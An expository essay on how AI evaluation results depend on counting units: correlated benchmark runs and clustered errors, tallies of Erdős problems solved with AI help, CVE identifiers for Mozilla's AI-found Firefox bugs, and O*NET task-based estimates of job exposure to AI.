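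Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. At that correlation, a model's 495 runs with one prompt gave as much information as about 125 independent results, and more runs on the same problems could not have raised that number above 133.

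An evaluator who treats the 495 runs as independent gets an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems of the same kind. For performance on these 99 problems alone, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because the only uncertainty is the randomness in the model's answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on new problems generalized accuracy and performance on the benchmark's own problems benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues used intervals suited to new problems, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard.

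Unlimited repeat runs would have narrowed those intervals by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The models ran at a low randomness setting, which tends to make repeated answers more alike, so extra runs might help more at higher settings. They also help more on some kinds of question. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-bench Hard tasks, but they answered individual questions less consistently on logical fallacies than on tables, so extra runs would add more information on the fallacies.

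Running each problem several times can still be worthwhile if new problems are expensive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per problem is the best use of a budget when a new problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

### When there are too few groups

Many benchmark papers report no error bars to correct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts the share that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests at 16%. The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024 and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

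Clustered standard errors work well with many groups. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations with 10,000 responses in at least 100 groups. The 95% confidence intervals that accounted for the groups contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those that ignored the groups contained it less often.

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few groups, because they provide too little evidence about how much groups differ. Suppose a model answers 20 questions on four passages and gets 15 right. If all five errors are on one passage, the clustered standard error is 22 points. If the passages have one, one, one and two errors, it is 4 points, less than half the ordinary standard error of 10 points. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a common minimum of about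 50 groups. They warn that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8–12%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the ordinary formulas on small benchmarks. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a model gets every question right, they give a standard error of zero, however short the test. In simulations with 100 unrelated questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On small tests with grouped questions, intervals from the clustered formula also contained the true value too rarely, and the only method that performed well was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. The comparison favoured that method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated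 the data from the same kind of model. They accept that the usual formulas work with thousands of questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formulas by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 from a small mathematics model's answers to GSM-Symbolic problems. The model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the model's score on the full collection fell from 99% to 51%.

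Resampling whole templates, much as METR's bootstrap resamples whole task families, raised that figure from 51% to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks and resampled whole projects. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one, because every resample then contains the same tasks and the interval has no width.

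Qiu got better results by estimating $\rho$ from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the sets with few sources, these intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time. For SWE-bench, estimating $\rho$ from the public results of three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. The correction worked less well for pass@16, where the intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates.

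### Testlets in educational testing

Educational testers call a group of questions about one text or problem a testlet. *Application of the Bi-Factor Multidimensional Item Response Theory Model to Testlet-Based Tests* (DeMars, 2006) gives reasons for using testlets. Students need to read a text only once to answer several questions, and linked questions can test more complicated problem-solving than separate ones.

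The drawback is lower reliability, which is how consistently a test separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, found that the traditional calculation substantially overestimated the reliability of two reading tests with four testlets each. *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) discusses a possible loss of reliability in the new SAT, the American college entrance test, which from 1994 put much more emphasis on questions about passages.

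One solution is to score the whole testlet as a single unit, so that a passage with five questions becomes one item worth 0 to 5 points. This removes the dependence between its questions from the analysis, but it discards information. Someone who gets only the two hardest questions right receives the same score as someone who gets only the two easiest right. Testers could treat every pattern of right and wrong answers as a separate result, but the number of patterns doubles with each added question, from 32 for five questions to 1,024 for ten.

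When groups are equal in size, scoring by group leaves a plain average unchanged, and a standard error calculated from the group scores is practically the same as Miller's clustered one. But group scores omit the results on individual questions, which matter when testers want to estimate the difficulty of each question or take account of which questions a person got right.

The alternative is to keep every question and add a group effect to an item response model. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, proposed such a model. If a person has ability $\theta$, and question $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, then the probability of a right answer is

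$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i-\gamma_g)}} .$$

Here $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and $\gamma_g$ is the extra difficulty this person has with testlet $g$. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might have a high $\gamma_g$ on a passage about them, which makes all of its questions harder. If $\gamma_g$ doesn't vary between people, the model reduces to the ordinary one for independent questions. *Using a New Statistical Model for Testlets to Score TOEFL* (Wainer and Wang, 2001) applied a testlet model to an English-language test because models that assume independence overestimate precision.

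This approach uses every answer and measures how strong each testlet's effect is, but it needs more assumptions. Because $a_i$ multiplies both ability and the group effect, a question that separates people well must also depend heavily on the passage. The bi-factor model that DeMars studied removes this restriction by giving each question a separate coefficient for the group effect, but this flexibility made the estimates for individual questions somewhat less accurate when the simulated testlets had no effect.

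Li, Li and Wang (2010), in *Application of a General Polytomous Testlet Model to the Reading Section*, fitted a similar model to a large English-language test. Allowing for the testlets had little effect on the estimates for individual questions but a larger effect on reliability. A different model that included several abilities fitted the data better, so adding a group effect doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

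AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers than tests for people. DeMars simulated 2,000 people per test, while NIST had 22 models. With only 22 models, estimates of several separate numbers for every question would be very unreliable. NIST used mixed models, which treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but, like the testlet models, required more assumptions.

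### Precision and other kinds of work

Which items count as related depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on new bugs from the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified can treat the projects as fixed and sample tasks from each, so differences between projects add no error. If the evaluator wants to predict performance on other Python projects, the choice of these 12 adds error, and the design effect applies.

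Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same project, but even a small correlation matters when a project supplies many tasks. If the 500 tasks came equally from the 12 projects, each project would have about 42 tasks and the design effect would be 2.4. As evidence about other projects, the suite would then be worth about 210 independent tasks. The real number of independent tasks is probably lower, because Django supplies nearly half of the suite.

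The choice of what to hold fixed across samples can change how often a confidence interval contains the true score. In an experiment on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qiu sorted the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each sample used only 12 of these combinations, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties.

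A standard error from SWE-bench does not show how much a model's performance might change on a different kind of work, such as designing a new program. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that adding items and narrowing the interval improves only the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of question. Its example is a coding benchmark whose problems come from a popular tutorial site. The rankings hardly change from run to run, but the leading models are the ones that saw the site in training, so the scores reflect memory instead of coding ability. Ten thousand more problems from the same site would reduce the standard error without fixing this.

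## Counting solved mathematics problems and software flaws

The designers of a benchmark choose its items before anyone takes the test. Two of the best-known figures about AI in 2026 are the number of Erdős problems it has helped to solve and the number of security flaws it has found in software. Both came from looser counts, where the list kept changing and anyone could add a success.

### What gets a number on the Erdős list

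The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, mainly in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In early 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them for his own use and put a couple of hundred on a website, according to Quanta Magazine. By 1 September 2026 the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

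Bloom decides what goes on the list. He explains in the site's FAQ that he wants to include every interesting problem, not everything Erdős ever asked. He includes questions that Erdős put in a published list of problems or offered money to solve, but usually leaves out a remark at the end of a long technical lemma asking whether the result can be improved. He also rewords some problems and includes a few that other people posed and Erdős liked to repeat.

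One problem number can cover several questions. Problem 713 contains two questions, whether a certain quantity in the theory of networks always grows as a power of the network's size and whether the exponent is always rational. A problem's page may also mention stronger and weaker variants, which have no numbers of their own.

This affects how many problems an AI system appears to have solved. AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for formal proofs, attempted 353 statements taken from Erdős problems and resolved nine. All of them were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine statements to seven numbered problems:

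| Problem | What the agent settled | Status on the site |
|---|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | The whole problem | Solved |
| 741 | Two of three readings of the word "density" in one part | Solved |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed | Open |

The agent therefore resolved nine of the 353 statements, a success rate of 2.5%. By the site's count, it solved five problems, of which four are undisputed. Dividing either number by 353 would not give a success rate on problems, because some of the statements are separate parts or variants of a problem.

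### When a problem counts as solved

The site's database has several statuses between solved and open. An open problem is "falsifiable" if a single counterexample would disprove it, and "verifiable" if a single example would prove it. A problem is "decidable" if only a finite computation remains, though it may be far too long to run. Mathematicians have also shown that a few problems can't be proved from the standard axioms, can't be disproved from them, or both.

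Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives the number in each category on 17 October 2026, when the list had 1,221 problems. The number of unsolved problems depends on where one draws the line:

| What counts as unsolved | Problems |
|---|---|
| Only those with the status "open" | 593 |
| Also verifiable and falsifiable problems | 625 |
| Also decidable problems | 633 |
| Also problems that the axioms can't fully settle | 645 |

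Willems uses the last of these rules, which gives 645. The site's colour coding treats the 12 problems in the bottom row as solved, which leaves 633. In February 2026, contributors to Formal Conjectures, a library of unsolved problems written in Lean, had to choose a rule for their own target. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, proposed the second rule, which gave 685 problems, and then agreed to add the eight decidable ones. Under the same rule, the number fell by 60 from February to Willems's figure, but comparing 685 with 645 gives a fall of only 40. New problems were also added to the list in those months, so 60 is not an exact count of the problems solved.

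Bloom said in the same discussion that the choice is partly a matter of taste. His example was a statement proved for all large numbers, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

The label "open" is also provisional. Bloom warns visitors to the site that a problem listed as open may already have a published solution that nobody has connected with the list. In the autumn of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working for OpenAI, used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. All ten solved problems could then be counted as solved, though nobody had proved anything new.

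The mathematician Terence Tao started a public log that separates full from partial solutions, and new work from already published solutions and those that people helped to produce. Problem 728 shows how many judgments one entry requires. Tao described it as solved more or less autonomously by AI, after some feedback on a first attempt. The solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it. Nobody had found the same result in the literature, but similar results with similar proofs existed. A stricter judge could reject the claim on any of these points.

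*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of attempts by language models, labels an answer "technicality" if it addresses the wording of a problem but not what the problem's author meant, and "trivial" if it follows at once from known results. Both kinds of answer can be mathematically correct, so a tally of correct proofs would include them.

The amount of human help allowed can also change. Epoch AI runs a separate collection of unsolved problems. Until September 2026, it credited AI with a solution only if the AI had worked entirely alone, and it credited humans with every other solution. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* then added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions where people directed the work but would probably not have succeeded without AI. Several problems changed category as a result.

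### Tallies that seem to disagree

In 2026, AI could look either very successful or very unsuccessful at Erdős problems, depending on the count:

| Count | Successes | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked solved with AI help, October 2025 to February 2026 | About 100 | Unknown |
| A public log of attempts | 1–2% | Attempts in the log |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | 353 formal statements |
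| FrontierMath Erdős, best model, August 2026 | 2 (3%) | 68 formal statements |

The first row is a number of problems, and the second is a rate. At a rate of 1–2%, AI would solve 7 to 13 of the roughly 650 unsolved problems. The other 90 or so in the first row could easily come from literature searches, which, according to Scientific American, made up most of the help AI had given.

The last two rows have similar percentages, but solving 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős is a greater achievement than solving 2.5% of the mixed set that AlphaProof Nexus attempted. That set was whatever contributors to Formal Conjectures had translated into Lean at the time. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the 68 of 652 open problems that he thought were the most interesting and difficult, and he required that a person's solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimates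 that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard before the benchmark appeared.

Success rates on open problems are also hard to compare over time, because solved problems are removed from the list. The easier ones tend to get solved first, so the rest are harder on average. Several models, each better than the last, could each solve 2% of the problems still open, and the success rate would not show the improvement.

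### A fixed list and a fixed budget

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that most evidence of AI's ability in research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős partly in response to his four objections:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so the public sees a numerator without a denominator. The benchmark reports a result for every problem on the list.
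- Companies often don't say how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. In the benchmark, a model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time.
- Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model. In the benchmark, the model works alone in a published harness.
- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature. Since the problems are open, the model can't copy a complete solution.

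Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely test different models on the same problems, which a fixed list also puts right.

OpenAI's announcement of ten results on 1 August 2026 illustrates the first objection. The company reported that running its model on each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The cost per solution would be less than $2,000 if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but up to $200,000 if it tried 1,000 at the same cost per problem.

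The benchmark handles the fourth objection least well. A model can't look up a full solution, but it may solve an open problem with a small change to a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that even famous problems sometimes have solutions of this kind, and that experts may need time to recognise a new idea. Later models may also learn published solutions in training. Evaluators can then drop those problems and compare all models on the rest, though this changes the denominator.

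Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the real prices turned out to be about twice as high. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the run, but they did not count it because it cost $405 at the real prices, which was over the budget. At Sol's prices, the same proofs would have given Astra a score of 4% instead of 3%.

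Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, Astra solved five of the 68, or 7%. The computing cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra succeeded on all six attempts at problem 74 and all four at problem 126, but on only one of three attempts at problems 548 and 571. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 problems it never solved.

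These runs produced 14 successful proofs or disproofs of five problems. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 also used three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. By that judgment, the 14 proofs and disproofs contain nine arguments. A mathematician might reasonably care most about the arguments, but they are harder to count than problems or proofs.

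Even a carefully chosen list can count one problem more than once. The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems, and three of the conjectures come from a single problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. A model that proved the answer was 5 could use that result to disprove the other two conjectures and earn three points out of 68, or 4.4%, more than Astra's whole score. If each numbered problem counted once, the same proof would earn 1.5%.

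Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think one new insight might solve all seven, though that would surprise them. Apart from the three colouring conjectures, they chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, but that doesn't make the problems statistically independent.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists these solutions separately from the benchmark scores and groups them by whether they came from official runs, Epoch AI's extra attempts, or elsewhere. The 25% includes everyone's solutions, regardless of cost, so it doesn't contradict the 3%.

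The score can also understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model must write its proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had solved a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model that found such a proof within the $300 budget could easily run out of money before it finished translating the proof into Lean, and would then score zero.

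### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a far larger set of results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

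The model solved or made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. The share it solved completely is lower, because the 372 include partial progress. If half of them were complete solutions, the model would have solved 4.7%. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives 18%, but this isn't a success rate, because there were almost two manuscripts on average for each of the 372 problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which left 719. The number of solved problems may not have fallen, because other manuscripts may cover the same problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts, or about 325, came with code for a proof checker. The share of problems with a checked proof may be different.

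Epoch AI describes the same release as "over 700 proofs". Proofs don't match problems one to one either. A proof can settle a problem without answering the question as Erdős put it. For example, AlphaProof Nexus settled problem 26 by disproving a weaker statement that another mathematician had proposed, which also disproved the original. A problem with three parts may need three proofs, and a paper can include all of them or only one.

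OpenAI's count answers Tao's first objection better than the company's August announcement did, because it includes a denominator. Using mostly single prompts also limits how much a person could have steered the model. But the 9.3% can't be compared directly with Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, because the model, problems, budget and definition of success were all different. The release includes solutions to many of the 68 problems on Bloom's list, so at least some of the solved problems were ones he considered important and hard.

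### When two software flaws get two identifiers

Security specialists have written rules for a similar counting problem. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program is an international effort that gives publicly disclosed security flaws their own identifiers, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It authorises several kinds of organisation to assign the identifiers, including many companies that do so for their own products. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, set out when to assign one identifier and when to assign several.

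The main test is independent fixability. If programmers can fix one flaw without fixing the other, the two should have separate identifiers. Suppose a calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store, and the wrong result then makes the program write past the end of a block of memory. If the second fault occurs only when the first one does, the two count as a single vulnerability. The rules also cover flaws that affect several products:

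| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws in one product, each fixable alone | Two |
| Two flaws that depend on each other | One |
| Unclear whether two flaws are fixable separately | One |
| Several products share the flawed code | One in total |
| Several products have the same flaw but no shared code | One per product |
| Unclear whether the products share code | One per product |
| A technical standard that no product can use safely | One in total |
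| A standard that products can use safely, but some don't | One per flawed product |

An organisation that isn't sure whether two flaws in a product are separable should assign them a single identifier, but if it isn't sure whether two products share code, it should assign one to each. The total therefore depends partly on how well the people counting understand the code. A more careful investigation could raise the count by showing that the flaws are separable, or lower it by showing that the products share code.

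The rules leave other decisions open. If a fix is incomplete, the organisation can treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier. It can also merge or split identifiers later. The CVE Program expects organisations to judge for themselves what "independently fixable" means and how many vulnerabilities there are, and it has a procedure for disputes.

The rules have also changed over time. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed deciding how many identifiers to assign by whether flaws can be fixed independently, rather than by their type. Under a test based on type, two flaws of the same kind might share an identifier even when each needs its own fix. The current rules forbid applying rule changes to old identifiers, so a chart covering many years may combine counts made under different rules.

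### Mozilla's 271 bugs

A company's own count of vulnerabilities can differ greatly from the number of identifiers in its security advisory. In April 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Mozilla's security advisory for that release lists only 43 identifiers (Mozilla, 2026).

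Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the difference. A bug reported by outsiders normally gets its own identifier. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under shared identifiers, and three of the 43 identifiers covered 154, 55 and 107 of these bugs. These total 316, more than 271, because Mozilla's staff also found bugs with other AI models, by hand, and by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail).

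| Unit | Count for Firefox 150 |
|---|---|
| Identifiers in the advisory | 43 |
| Identifiers that name Claude in the credits | 3 |
| Bugs in the three group identifiers | 316 |
| Bugs that Mozilla credits to Mythos Preview | 271 |

If each of the other 40 identifiers covers a single bug, Mozilla fixed 356 bugs in this release, about eight for every identifier. Searching the advisory for "Claude" to measure AI's contribution would find three identifiers, all for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported earlier and that are not among the 271. The search would miss the whole project because the credits for the three groups list Mozilla's staff.

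Judging by the advisory, Mozilla grouped the bugs by which versions of its software contained them. The group of 154 affected only the current versions of Firefox and Mozilla's email program, Thunderbird. The group of 107 also affected one older version that Mozilla still supports for organisations, and the group of 55 affected two such versions. This grouping helps people work out which version to update, but it has little to do with how many separate mistakes programmers made.

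Mozilla's groups of bugs don't seem to follow the test of independent fixability, unless every bug in a group depends on the others. But the rules recommend this test and don't require it. Mozilla says that some browser makers assign no identifiers to bugs they find themselves. Comparing browsers by counting identifiers would make those companies' products look safer than Firefox, even if they had just as many flaws.

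It is also unclear whether all 271 bugs are vulnerabilities as the CVE Program defines them, since its definition requires that someone can exploit them. Mozilla presumes in its advisory only that attackers could have exploited some of the bugs in each group with enough effort. It doesn't usually build an attack to test whether a bug can be exploited. It rates bugs that cause certain kinds of memory error as high severity and assumes that any of them could be dangerous. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A low rating can mean that the bug causes a crash that does no lasting harm.

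An attack is a larger unit still. Mozilla explains that attackers generally have to combine several serious bugs to break into Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. The 271 bugs were therefore not 271 complete ways to take over a user's computer.

Mozilla continued to group bugs after April. For Firefox 152.0.4, released in June, Mozilla (2026) put several memory bugs under one identifier. Averlon's *CVE-2026-74989* describes a group of internally found bugs that were fixed in Firefox 154 and share a single severity score of 9.8 out of 10. One score can't describe every bug in a group, so an average severity over identifiers would also be misleading.

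### Found, reported and fixed

Mozilla's monthly totals count bugs, so grouping doesn't affect them. The company fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in each month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total includes the 271 bugs announced for Firefox 150, 41 from outside reports, and 111 others that Mozilla's own staff found. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other AI models, and a third came from methods such as fuzzing. AI models in Mozilla's own system thus found roughly 345 of the 423, or about 82%. Some outside reports may also have come from AI.

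A count of fixes rises when people search harder or repair bugs more quickly, even if programmers make no more mistakes than before. So the jump in April doesn't mean that Firefox became less secure. Two of the bugs Mozilla has described were 15 and 20 years old.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Grouping several bugs under one identifier could make such a total too low. If Mozilla had given each of its 316 grouped bugs its own identifier, Firefox 150 alone would have added 313 more. But the total would rise without any change in the software if companies began to assign identifiers to their own bugs, which they used to fix quietly.

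A count also depends on the stage at which a flaw is counted. An AI system first suggests a possible flaw, and someone then has to confirm it, check that it isn't a duplicate, report it and fix it. Mozilla's early experiments with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. The least accurate system could therefore have the highest count of suspected flaws. Mozilla's later system runs a test for each suspected bug, which removes most guesses before they reach a programmer.

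The counts at later stages can differ just as much. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This means 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. That percentage depends on how quickly maintainers fix valid flaws, so it doesn't measure how many reports were right or how well the AI finds flaws.

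CVE identifiers don't correspond exactly to any of these stages. An organisation can assign one before a fix exists, but only for a flaw that someone has disclosed or intends to disclose. Thousands of reports that maintainers are still working on privately could be missing from the published list. The count may then jump when they release fixes, months after the AI found the flaws.

### Repeatable counts, unequal units

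The two lists differ most in how much a reader can check. Bloom has published criteria for including a problem but no general rule for when to split one, and he regards "solved" as partly a matter of taste. Outsiders can apply the CVE Program's rule to the same flaws and point out where a company such as Mozilla departs from it. Results on FrontierMath Erdős are easier still to check. A model has to prove or disprove an exact statement in Lean, and a program checks whether it has succeeded, so anyone who repeats the check should get the same result.

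Despite that precision, Bloom had to use judgment when a numbered problem contained several questions. He chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. The program could then check whether a proof was valid, but not whether he had chosen the right question.

Units counted under a clear rule can still differ in difficulty and importance. One of Astra's successful attempts at problem 74 cost $47, and one at problem 1 cost $1,384, yet each problem counts once. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. Other problems on the site were so obscure that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom listed them. In software, a bug that lets a web page run an attacker's code can count the same as one that only crashes a tab.

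Both lists include rough information about importance that an evaluator could use as weights. Erdős offered prizes for some problems, and Bloom thinks the amount often reflects how hard or interesting Erdős found a problem. But Erdős wasn't consistent, and many of the problems Bloom chose as the hardest have no prize, so weighting by prize money would count them as zero. Mozilla's severity ratings cover every bug but have only a few levels. If a high-severity bug counted as three points, a moderate one as two and a low one as one, the 271 bugs would total 711 points out of a possible 813. Those weights are arbitrary, since the ratings don't show that a high-severity bug is three times as harmful as a low one.

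## Counting the tasks in a job

Claims about AI and employment often take the form "AI can do 40% of the tasks in this occupation". Such a claim requires a list of the occupation's tasks, and most researchers use the one in O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor.

### What O\*NET lists

Version 31.0 of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted 18,796 statements for 923 occupations in version 30.2, or about 20 per occupation, in *Who Counts as Exposed?*.

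A task statement is usually one sentence that begins with a verb. Each statement counts as one task, though some cover far more work than others. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the job of online merchant, "Deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment". *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) quotes another statement, "Write fiction or nonfiction prose", which could take up most of a novelist's career.

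These statements lack the starting state and test of success that a benchmark task needs. Researchers have to judge each statement as it stands, or write specific examples of it and test those.

O\*NET also surveys workers about the tasks in their occupation. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* has three kinds of rating for 911 occupations:

- Relevance is the share of workers who say the task is part of their job.
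- Importance is an average on a five-point scale. The survey doesn't define "importance" any further.
- Frequency has seven levels, from yearly or less to hourly or more.

A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its importance at least 3. All other tasks are "supplemental". None of the ratings measures how long a task takes.

O\*NET also groups tasks into broader activities, which can hide differences that matter for AI. Eloundou and colleagues point out that the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" includes both the online merchant's email and a casino cashier cashing cheques in person. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that estimates of what AI can do in an occupation change somewhat with the level of grouping. For O\*NET's 41 broadest activities, it lowers its estimates to allow for their imprecision.

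### Splitting a statement and weighting by time

Suppose a writer's job has five listed tasks: writing (50% of working time), meeting editors (20%), interviewing people (15%), giving readings (10%) and answering letters (5%). AI can do the writing and the letters, which is two tasks out of five. Now split writing into planning (10% of working time), drafting (30%) and revising (10%):

| How the list treats writing | Share of tasks AI can do | Share of time |
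|---|---|---|
| One task, which AI can do | 40% | 55% |
| Three tasks, all of which AI can do | 57% | 55% |
| Three tasks, of which AI can do only drafting | 29% | 35% |

The first two rows describe the same AI and the same job. Weighting by time removes the effect of the split, because the three parts together take the same time as the original task.

Weighting tasks by time doesn't help if the way a job is split changes which work qualifies. Many studies count a task if AI would at least halve the time it takes. Suppose AI cuts drafting from 30 hours to 5 but doesn't speed up the 10 hours of planning or the 10 hours of revising. If writing is listed as one task, its time falls from 50 hours to 25, so it just qualifies, and 55% of the job's time counts. If the three parts are listed separately, only drafting qualifies, and the share falls to 35%.

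Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated how much time workers spend on each task in 876 real occupations. If workers do task $i$ on average $f_i$ times a day and it takes $w_i$ hours each time, then it takes up $f_i w_i$ hours of the day, and

$$\sum_i f_i\,w_i = 7 \text{ hours}.$$

The frequencies come from O\*NET. For the durations, the researchers asked a language model which task in each pair takes longer, turned its answers into a ranking, and solved for durations that fit both the ranking and the seven-hour day. Time weights changed some occupations' scores dramatically:

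| Occupation | Share of tasks that AI could speed up | Share of time on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

AI could help massage therapists with treatment plans and records, which take up little of their day, whereas actuaries spend most of their day on analysis and calculation. Weighting tasks by time also replaced 11 of the 25 highest-scoring occupations. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, and the new ones included economists and statisticians.

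The exact percentages are uncertain. In 64% of occupations, no set of durations fitted the full ranking, and the researchers had to drop part of it. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks. The estimated rankings agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's ranking did. This reasonably supports the order of the tasks, but not a figure as precise as 89%.

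### Rating tasks for exposure

Eloundou and colleagues called a task "exposed" if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. In 2023, people and an early version of GPT-4 rated O\*NET's tasks by this rule. A task got full credit if a chatbot alone was enough and partial credit if it needed extra software. An occupation's exposure is then

$$E=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

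where $e_i$ is 1 for direct exposure, $\delta$ for exposure that needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one.

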